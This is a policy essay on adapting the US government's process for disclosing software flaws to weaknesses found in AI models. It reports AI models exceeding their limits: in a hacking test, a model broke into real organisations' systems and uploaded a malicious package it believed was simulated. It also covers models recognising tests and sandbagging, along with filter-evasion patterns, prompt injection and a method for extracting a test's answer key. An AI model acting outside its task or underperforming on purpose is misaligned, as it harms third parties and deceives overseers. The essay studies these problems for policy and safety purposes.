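Governments share an interest in preventing some AI accidents. If a Chinese or American model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, people in both countries could die. But RAND warns that many AI safety techniques also make models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can make it refuse dangerous requests or follow Communist Party doctrine. Research into models' inner workings has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. A more reliable model is also easier to use in weapons, much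 as American officials feared that better locks would let Pakistan keep its warheads at higher readiness. RAND therefore prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as how to report incidents.

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter. A short lead is a better reason to withhold a new training method than a warning that a common kind of safeguard fails. A rival's unsafe model remains dangerous during those months, and its weakness gives the United States little advantage unless American agencies plan to exploit it.

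Sharing also depends on experts already knowing each other. RAND credits earlier contacts between experts for the cooperation with the Soviet Union and blames a lack of such contacts for the failure to cooperate with China and Pakistan on the locks. Even nuclear contacts with China are now limited. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, held a meeting of Chinese and American nuclear security experts in July because strategic competition had derailed official talks (NTI, 2026).

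Separating a principle from its details is harder for AI. The government could publish a Walske-style target for a filter, such as letting through no more than one dangerous request in a million. To be 95% confident that a filter meets this target, testers would need to run about three million randomly sampled dangerous requests without a failure, which is feasible for software. Attackers' requests are not a random sample, because attackers keep trying until something works and then reuse it. A more meaningful target would therefore state how many hours a skilled attacker should need to get past the filter. Adding a second filter may not help as much as adding a second strong link does in a nuclear weapon, because wording that fools one filter may well fool another trained on similar examples.

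Even a general explanation can help an attacker. Reading in 1961 that a stray current could arm the Goldsboro bomb would not have given anyone a bomb, but someone who reads today that long conversations weaken a model's filter can immediately try it. The developer therefore needs the explanation before the public does, though the developer of an open-weight model may have no way to repair every copy. The example of the Soviet operators shows why it is dangerous to give developers only a rule. A company told to limit the length of conversations, but not why, might well relax the limit when customers complain.

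## How do governments decide whether to disclose a software flaw, and would that work for AI?

The US government has a fixed procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to disclose flaws in ordinary software. Neither the NSA in the DES case nor the Soviet reactor designers had a fixed procedure for deciding whom to warn. The VEP covers zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not repaired. An agency that discovers a zero-day can use it to break into a foreign network, or it can tell the maker, whose repair, or patch, will protect both Americans and the foreign network. Officials call this choice an equities decision because they weigh the government's interest in keeping the finding secret against the public's interest in having it.

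The US government created its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that agencies had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". But the process had barely been working. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, acknowledged in Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held.

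### The 2017 charter

The current rules are in the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Agencies must submit flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A device that its owner has set up badly does not count as a flaw. A submission then goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
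2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, it has seven business days to reach an agreement with the finder. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly or sooner if necessary.
4. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.
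5. If the decision is to disclose, the finder informs the maker, preferably within seven business days. If it is to withhold, the board reconsiders every year until the government discloses the flaw or it becomes public or harmless.

A disputed flaw can therefore take about two months to reach the maker even if nobody appeals.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part as part of the Defense Department, with both its spying and defensive sides represented. Nobody from outside government has a seat.

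The board considers four kinds of interest. For defense, members ask how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to offset the risk of alerting attackers. Intelligence and police agencies explain what they could achieve with the flaw and whether they could achieve it another way. Members also consider the effect on the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The charter gives no weights or scores for these considerations. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge such risks, because they cannot tell how many other companies have built the flawed code into medical devices or bank machines.

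Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw by default, unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. He defended keeping a few flaws in a White House post, for use against "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go undetected. The board can also choose a middle course, such as telling selected organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or limiting how agencies may use it.

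Some flaws never reach the board, for example because an agency may have agreed with a private seller or a foreign government to keep them confidential. A classified annex lists the excluded categories. The board and the intelligence committees in Congress learn how many flaws agencies exclude, but the public does not. In 2016, after paying an outside firm to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, the FBI similarly told the White House that it had nothing to submit because it had bought a tool without the technical details.

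Britain's process, which GCHQ described publicly in 2018, has a similar default. The head of the NCSC chairs its oversight committee, and a senior judge reviews how the process works. The American process has no independent reviewer of that kind, though congressional intelligence committees receive classified reports.

### The first public figures

Since 2019, Title 50 of the U.S. Code has required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many software flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched. In 2022, Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix.

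In January 2025, Senator Ron Wyden released ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the first such appendix to become public. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, 29 on first review and ten after withholding them in earlier years. The number patched was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies did not collect it. ODNI does not appear to have published figures for any other year, although Zetter Zero Day reported that the reporting requirement reached back to 2018.

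The government has long claimed that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that was true of first reviews in 2023, the board considered about 32 new flaws and withheld about three. But it also released ten flaws that it had previously withheld, more than it would withhold in three years at that rate. The board may have reviewed many more flaws in earlier years or cleared an old backlog, or the 90% may include flaws that the government disclosed only after using them for years. The appendix does not contain enough information to tell which, and the claim never covered flaws excluded from review.

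An aide to Wyden complained that the public cannot learn how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. An administration can also change whether disclosure is the default without legislation, because the law requires only reporting. Jason Healey of Columbia University, who has twice worked on cybersecurity in the White House, said he could "easily imagine" the Trump administration withholding flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them.

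The missing patch count matters because a disclosure protects nobody until the maker repairs the flaw and users install the repair. Anthropic tracks repairs in Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software. By September 2026 it had disclosed 2,300 flaws in open-source projects and knew that developers had patched 421 of them, or 18%, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The NSA has far fewer flaws to follow and could presumably track repairs too.

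### One flaw the NSA kept and one it disclosed

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in the Windows feature for sharing files over a network. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency used it for more than five years, gathered a great deal of intelligence with it, and debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

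On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers and reached more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries. It disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya. The White House estimated that it cost $10 billion.

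Microsoft had offered a patch for two months before WannaCry, and most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that the patch covered. Users who didn't install it share the blame with the NSA, but a warning in 2012 would have given them five years instead of two months. The NSA may also have lost control of related tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Chinese hackers had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published the ones they had, perhaps after capturing them during an American attack.

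In January 2020 the NSA reported a different Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, to Microsoft and for the first time took public credit for such a report. Windows uses digital certificates to check which organisation a program or website comes from. For some certificates, the owner creates a public key by multiplying an agreed starting point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. Windows checked that a certificate's public key matched a trusted one, but not that the certificate used the agreed starting point. An attacker could therefore choose a number and a different starting point that together produced the same public key. Windows would then accept malicious software as the work of a trusted company.

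Microsoft released a patch on the day of the announcement and had seen no attacks. Within about a day, outside researchers had published working demonstrations of how to exploit the flaw, an example of the charter's concern that disclosure can alert attackers. Disclosure was a fairly easy choice in this case because the flaw affected hundreds of millions of computers, including the government's own, and Microsoft could repair it with one update. The public learned about the case because the NSA chose to take credit, so it is little evidence of how the agency handles flaws that are more useful for espionage.

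### How likely is someone else to find the same flaw?

Withholding a flaw is much safer if nobody else will find it. Suppose others have the same probability *r* of finding it each year. The chance that they miss it for *t* years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the chance that someone has found it by then is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

Two studies from 2017 give values for *r*. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, checked how many of more than 200 zero-days collected by a private group of hackers had since become public. The chance of becoming public was 5.7% within a year, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reported, and less than 1% within 90 days. The group's zero-days remained usable for 6.9 years on average. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked instead for duplicate reports among 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating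 system and the OpenSSL encryption library.

The second study's first version overestimated the yearly rate at 15% to 20%, a figure people often quote. Herr and Schneier explained in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also withdrew a calculation that applied their rates to the NSA's collection. After checking the records by hand, they and Morris arrived at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

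| Yearly rate | Basis | Chance after 3 years | Chance after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 16% | 25% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 33% | 49% |
| 17.5% | Middle of the withdrawn 15–20% range | 44% | 62% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 52% | 71% |

The formula is only a rough guide, because the rediscovery rate does not stay constant. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, only ten of 195 came after more than six months. A flaw that nobody else reports in the first few months may therefore be less likely to be rediscovered than the table suggests. But part of the drop comes from the study's method, since people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has patched it.

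The studies also looked at different flaws. The second included only flaws that somebody had reported, which favours the kinds many people look for, while the hackers in the first had chosen flaws they expected to last. An intelligence agency's collection probably resembles the hackers' more closely. Both methods miss cases where a rival agency finds a flaw and secretly uses it. Lawfare similarly objected that the RAND study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of the process were worried about something slightly different.

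Columbia University researchers once estimated that the NSA held between 50 and 250 zero-days. Even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, other people would find about three out of 50 within a year, or 14 out of 250. These figures don't include theft, which is how EternalBlue became public.

### What AI has changed

In 2017, people looked for flaws by hand or with fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties found it with the same fuzzer, and noted that malicious people were more likely to get hold of a tool if it was widely available. AI models are far more capable tools for finding flaws, and millions of people have the same ones. If two agencies ask the same model to examine the same code, they may well find the same flaw.

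Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) uses the term "half-day" for zero-days that have lost value this way. The firm, which specialises in finding vulnerabilities, warned that a buyer might pay for a flaw and then learn that a rival already had it. The company that runs the AI model may also be able to see what its customers have found. The Atlantic Council, a research group in Washington, concluded in 2025 that governments "can almost never be sure" that nobody else has a capability they hold. Neither source measured a new yearly rate of rediscovery. If AI raised that rate to 50%, a flaw would have an 88% chance of being rediscovered within three years, and an annual review would come too late for half of the flaws.

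The time available for repairs has shrunk too. Five years ago, attackers took about ten months to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. They now take three hours, while organisations need 243 days on average to install a patch, according to *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026). CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that exploitation now begins seven days before the patch on average, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018. The two estimates are measured from different events, but a two-month equities review is slow by either one.

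*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws means the government must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations. Daniel's view carries some weight because he oversaw the disclosure process in the Obama White House and defended it in public. The paper's case is strong on rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. AI also makes it easier for an agency to replace a flaw it gives up, so the agency loses less by disclosing than it did in 2017.

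The number of flaws already being reported complicates the argument for disclosure. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA itself, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. A software maker with thousands of reports to handle gains little from another about a flaw that nobody else is likely to find, and fixing it could delay work on flaws that criminals are already using. An agency could use this as an excuse to keep every flaw secret. Its reasoning would be more credible if it had to show, for each flaw, why rediscovery was unlikely.

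*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who led a cybersecurity review for President Obama. She called for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to fix flaws faster, by managing patches together and investing in automated repair, before adversaries exploit the backlog.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

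The administration responded to the flood with Gold Eagle, the voluntary clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 set up. The White House launched it in mid-July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. AI developers and infrastructure operators can report flaws that their models have found. Gold Eagle's staff check that the flaws are real, merge duplicate reports, decide which are most urgent and pass them on to software makers through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. They also help distribute patches.

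The law firm Wiley explained in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle does not replace ordinary disclosure programmes or attack reporting. The firm advised companies to check their legal protection before taking part, because the 2015 law that shields them from liability for sharing such information was due to expire on 30 September. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, although the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

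Gold Eagle also does not change how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. It is meant to get flaws repaired, but it is managed in part by the department that includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which attack foreign networks. Companies would have more reason to trust it if the government publicly promised not to exploit a submitted flaw before the software's maker had repaired it. The VEP charter does not settle whether such use is allowed, because it exempts flaws reported by outside researchers that officials intend to disclose quickly.

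Staff who merge duplicate reports will also see how often unconnected companies report the same flaw, and how far apart the reports arrive. That could give the review board a current estimate of rediscovery to replace the figures from 2017, and the government could publish the overall rate without describing any individual flaw.

### Can a developer repair an AI model?

The reason to disclose a software flaw is that its maker can then fix it. Whether a flaw in an AI model can be fixed depends on who controls the copies of the model and whether anyone knows how to fix it.

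A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for every customer at once, without relying on users to install a patch. WannaCry spread because users had not installed one. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described making such changes during joint testing with CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have combined them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

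At Anthropic, both institutes tested the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content and found one way around them that worked for many kinds of request. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because blocking that one method would have left the underlying weakness in place. Both companies published general descriptions of the problems without instructions for reproducing them.

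The testing went smoothly partly because CAISI and UK AISI do not carry out hacking operations. If the NSA had found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions, some of its staff would have wanted to use it against foreign targets. The problem that was fixed quickly was also the one most like an ordinary software flaw. Engineers can often show that a patch has fixed a flaw in a program, but retraining a model or a classifier usually only makes a failure rarer. Retraining may also make the model refuse more harmless requests, so the developer has to test the repair against ordinary use as well as attacks.

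Flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the weights it has already released. The charter's question about whether enough users will install the patch still applies. Companies that host the model may switch to the corrected version, but malicious users will keep the old one, and they can often remove a model's refusals with a little extra training anyway. For models such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, a warning mainly helps the businesses that use them, which can add their own filters or choose another model.

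Some weaknesses affect many models at once. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues reported that text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and others. They told the companies before publishing. The companies could block the specific examples, but nobody had a general fix. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads, is a similar problem. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully eliminate it, because current models do not reliably separate instructions from other text.

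The closest precedent from ordinary computing is a pair of processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre in June 2017, and the companies worked with a small group of others until the news leaked in January 2018. They had prepared partial defences, some of which slowed computers down, but a full repair required new processors. Senators criticised Intel for not telling the US government in advance. A shared weakness in AI models would raise the same problem of whom to tell first, and the next generation of models may have the weakness too.

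Disclosing a flaw is useful even when no fix exists. Developers can monitor for the attack or stop giving a model access to private data, and researchers can look for a fix. But warning the public early could expose every user to attack until one is found. There is a stronger case for telling developers and a limited group of researchers first, and setting a date to decide whether to tell everyone else.

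### What an equities process for AI would have to change

The process would first need a different definition of what agencies must submit. The U.S. Code describes a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A way to hijack an AI agent clearly fits. A filter that lets through questions about weapons might fit, since people can exploit it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test has a serious fault that can do harm without anyone attacking it. Officials could argue that such a finding does not belong in the process, although alignment researchers would particularly want it.

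The exclusions would matter even more for AI than for software. CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements that protect the developers' confidential information. If an AI process copied the charter's exception for agreements with private partners, developers could use their contracts to keep most test findings out of review. A better rule would let developers protect their trade secrets and ask for time to fix flaws, but not veto a warning to other developers whose models have the same weakness.

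The board would need different members. CAISI could take part through the Commerce Department, which already has a seat. The health department has none, although biological misuse is one of the main dangers that testers look for. Officials might also include a few cleared scientists from outside government who do not work for an AI developer. They would have no offensive programme to protect, and they could judge whether a finding would help researchers more than attackers. The current criteria include whether disclosure would alert attackers, but they are based on the assumption that a patch will soon make the information useless, whereas an AI finding may stay dangerous for years.

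Yearly reconsideration is also too slow, because developers often replace a model within a year. The board could instead review a withheld finding whenever a developer releases a major new model or someone independently reports the same weakness. It should also record whether the developer fixed the weakness and whether testers confirmed the fix on the new version. Otherwise the public might get another report in which the number of fixes is unknown.

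Several published proposals cover parts of this. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", through existing channels for software flaws. It did not specify who would decide what was appropriate or how an agency could object. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed giving outside researchers a standard form for reporting AI flaws and legal protection for good-faith testing, and creating a coordination centre to pass reports to every affected developer. Such a centre would suit flaws that many models share. In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a government clearinghouse where developers and others could report dangerous capabilities early, so that relevant agencies could prepare defences.

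ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* described Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private vulnerabilities equities process. Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit flaws in other companies' software, and it gave defenders access before wider release. But Glasswing deals with flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in AI models, and Anthropic can change the project's terms at any time.

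None of these proposals deals with an agency that wants to keep an AI weakness for its own use, which is the situation the VEP was designed for. The NSA could already bring an AI weakness to the existing board if it counted as a flaw in an information system. That would probably work reasonably well for a flaw that lets attackers hijack an AI agent, since the developer could repair it and the board has handled similar choices before. But if a weakness has no known repair, the board's usual options of telling the developer or keeping it secret would both leave out the researchers most likely to find a repair.

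## Which findings from a secret AI test would help alignment research, and which would spread a capability?

An official deciding what to release from a secret AI test can judge each part of it separately. After a cleared tester finds that a filter fails, the laboratory holds the questions and their answers, the elicitation method, and the threshold at which officials start to worry. It also has the model's score, a record of everything the model wrote and did, a description of how the filter failed, and perhaps a remedy. Someone planning an attack would want the questions and the elicitation method most, while an alignment researcher would usually learn more from the record and the description of the failure.

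| Part of the test | Use to an alignment researcher | Use to a misuser or rival developer | Safest useful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Check what the test measures; run it on other models | Learn hazardous facts; train a model on them to gain the ability or inflate its score | Harmless substitute questions, plus the number and general topics of the real ones |
| Elicitation method | Judge whether a low score means inability or a weak test | Draw the same ability out of similar models | The effort spent and whether safeguards were on; the method only to the developer and cleared testers |
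| Threshold | See how much margin officials allow | Train a model to score just below it | A description in words of the ability that counts |
| Score | Compare the secret test with public ones; follow trends | Learn that an ability exists, which model has it, or how far behind a rival is | One rounded score per model, or pass/fail |
| Record of the model's behaviour | Study whether the model recognises tests, underperforms or exceeds its instructions | Copy the working steps of an attack | Counts of each behaviour; full records only from harmless tasks |
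| Type of safeguard failure | Explain the fault and look for it in other models | Try it at once on public models | The developer first, then the general type without examples |
| Remedy | Test how well it works and how many harmless requests it blocks | Practise getting past it; infer the gap it closes | The principle and its measured effect, but not the working filter |

Helping alignment research conflicts most with containing a capability when the findings concern elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Nobody can interpret a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried, but a method that draws a dangerous ability out of one model may work on others. Testers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used and whether they switched the safeguards off. A remedy is easier to share because a rival developer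 that copies it makes its own model safer. The US National Nuclear Security Administration shared one when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear conversations.

### What a misuse test can reveal about alignment

The known classified tests mostly produce scores, such as a model solving 70% of a set of hacking tasks, and an alignment researcher can do little with these. The records of the same tests can be much more valuable if somebody examines how the model behaved as well as whether it succeeded.

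In hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular, Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed on 30 July 2026 that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

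In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic tested whether the evidence supported that conclusion by showing each piece separately to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

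The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to the upload, signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a line explicitly saying that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

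These findings about alignment came from a test of hacking ability, and a reader can use them without knowing the target or the attack code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case from a government test. UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's hacking tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

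Secret tests could also show whether models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Because it was right, the researchers could not tell how the newer models would behave on a real network. A classified test that uses realistic equipment and unpublished material may be harder to recognise. An agency could publish how often a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and how the model's behaviour differed in those cases.

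A model may also underperform on purpose. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering other questions normally. Testers can look for this by checking whether stronger elicitation raises scores more on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. If it raised a model's score from 30% to 70% on weapon questions but only from 65% to 70% on ordinary chemistry, the model had been holding back on the weapon questions. The cause might be a safeguard or deliberate underperformance, and the record would help testers distinguish the two. All four percentages could be published without revealing any of the questions.

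Unlike developers, governments have realistic dangerous material that no model has seen in training. Developers build their safeguards largely from public examples and cannot easily tell whether the safeguards will recognise anything else. An agency could report that a filter blocked, say, 98% of public test questions about weapons but only 80% of classified ones on the same topics. To measure this, testers would have to run the ordinary version of the model as well as the version with reduced safeguards that developers often give them.

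However, an agency that runs a test only a few hundred times will probably miss rare behaviour. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Anthropic missed some relevant transcripts in its first search. Agencies would therefore need to keep and pool complete records, and to have staff who can recognise a misaligned model, which the people who design hacking tests may not be able to do.

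### Why publishing a true finding can be dangerous

The usual name for this problem is an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details, because a capable scientist who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when a publication directs an adversary to the most promising of many facts that are already public.

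The exact questions in a weapons test are a data hazard, and a passing score may be an idea hazard. A report that ranks public sources by how much they helped a model could be an attention hazard even if it contained nothing new. Bostrom also warned that an enemy can steal the knowledge military research produces. Testing carries the same risk, because a laboratory's set of 200 good questions about weapon design would be worth stealing.

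Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is so broad that almost any finding about a powerful model satisfies it. He catalogued possible harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of information, so an official cannot justify withholding a finding just by calling it an information hazard. Secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

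An official deciding whether to release a finding needs to know whether it would help attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare them. Publication does little for attackers who would discover the knowledge themselves, or who cannot understand or apply it. It does most for attackers who could use a finding but would not have discovered it themselves. Defenders benefit if they did not already know of the problem, if more people will now look for a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can reach everyone at an acceptable cost.

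Publishing a software flaw is often better than keeping it secret, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this held for AI. They pointed to criminals who had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

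That conclusion applies less well to alignment findings. If a test shows that a model ignores the limits of its task, developers gain a good deal because they can change how they train it, while attackers gain little because they want a model that follows their instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe made a related point in an appendix, writing that a key solution to accidents is to fix the technology itself instead of the society around it. Their estimate for misuse also dates from the debate over GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and they called their analysis preliminary. It left out the wider benefits of open science, such as letting outsiders hold laboratories to account.

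Some safety findings can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which generates fake news articles, and a detector for them. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect. Anyone with unlimited access to an AI safeguard could similarly test attacks against it until some got through, which is a good reason to publish the principle behind a filter and its error rates but keep the filter itself private.

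Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers should not justify publishing a finding on the basis that somebody else will soon publish it, because a field that reasoned this way would publish everything. They wanted each researcher to ask what rule the whole field should follow. Their objection is weaker for a government that has evidence of imminent publication, since withholding the finding would then protect nobody. But an agency that tests many models is effectively setting a rule for all its findings, and it can apply that rule consistently.

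The number of people looking for flaws also matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models of conflict, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose attackers and defenders each have an independent probability *p* of finding a given software flaw, and defenders fix every flaw they find. The probability that attackers find the flaw and defenders miss it is *p*(1 − *p*), which rises from 9% when *p* is 10% to 25% when *p* is 50%, then falls back to 9% when *p* is 90%.

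An agency may make matters worse by telling only a few more people where to look for a flaw, though a large, well-funded search would help. This assumes that defenders can repair what they find. Developers often only make an AI failure rarer, so the gains from a large search would be smaller.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that test results, question sets, elicitation techniques and specially trained dangerous models could spread the capabilities that testers were trying to measure. Other people could train models on the questions. Competitors who learned from a score that they were behind might cut back on safety to catch up.

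The 2023 paper suggested that developers promptly report unexpected alignment problems to each other, describing the training only in general terms unless a particular method was causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed a threshold, which could be set high to avoid revealing detailed scores. This is the same division as in the table, but the paper proposed it for reports between developers, who can act on a warning. A public report also reaches people who would misuse it. High thresholds also mean that other developers and governments get the warning late.

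Withholding a test's questions and methods also makes it hard to tell whether the test is good. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much red-teaming for being done in private and producing only brief summaries that nobody can reproduce. The paper proposes harmless proxy tasks, which researchers would first validate by checking that they predict performance on similar tasks. As an example of a standard, it suggests that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance. That seems a low threshold for a decision about weapons, since up to three quarters of the variation would remain unexplained.

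One proposal is for government AI institutes to keep a restricted register of study plans. Testers would file their methods before collecting any data, and approved auditors could later check whether the testers had followed them. This would make it harder for testers to drop an inconvenient result, while keeping the methods private.

### How much a score gives away

Suppose an agency has 200 secret multiple-choice questions with four options each, and publishes only the number that a model answered correctly. One bit of information is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. The score has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, so it can reveal at most log₂(201), or about 7.65 bits. The whole answer key contains 400 bits, two for each question. If outsiders already knew that the score would fall between 120 and 140, it could reveal at most log₂(21), or about 4.4 bits. A pass or fail result would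 reveal at most one bit.

These small numbers offer little protection if somebody can submit answers repeatedly. An attacker might start by answering A to every question and noting the score, then change the first answer to B and submit again. If the score rises by one, B is correct. If it falls by one, A was correct. If it stays the same, the answer must be C or D, and one more submission will show which. The attacker can find all 200 answers this way in at most 401 submissions, or about 300 on average.

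The simplest defence is to limit submissions. Each score reveals at most 7.65 of the key's 400 bits, so even an attacker with a perfect strategy would need at least 53 submissions to be certain of the whole key. Five submissions would reveal at most 38 bits, or 22 if the agency also rounded scores to the nearest five percentage points.

Rounding alone is less effective. One answer is worth only half a percentage point, so most single changes would no longer affect the published score. But the attacker can keep changing answers until the published score moves. The true score is then next to a rounding threshold, where one answer is enough to change the published score back, so the original method works again.

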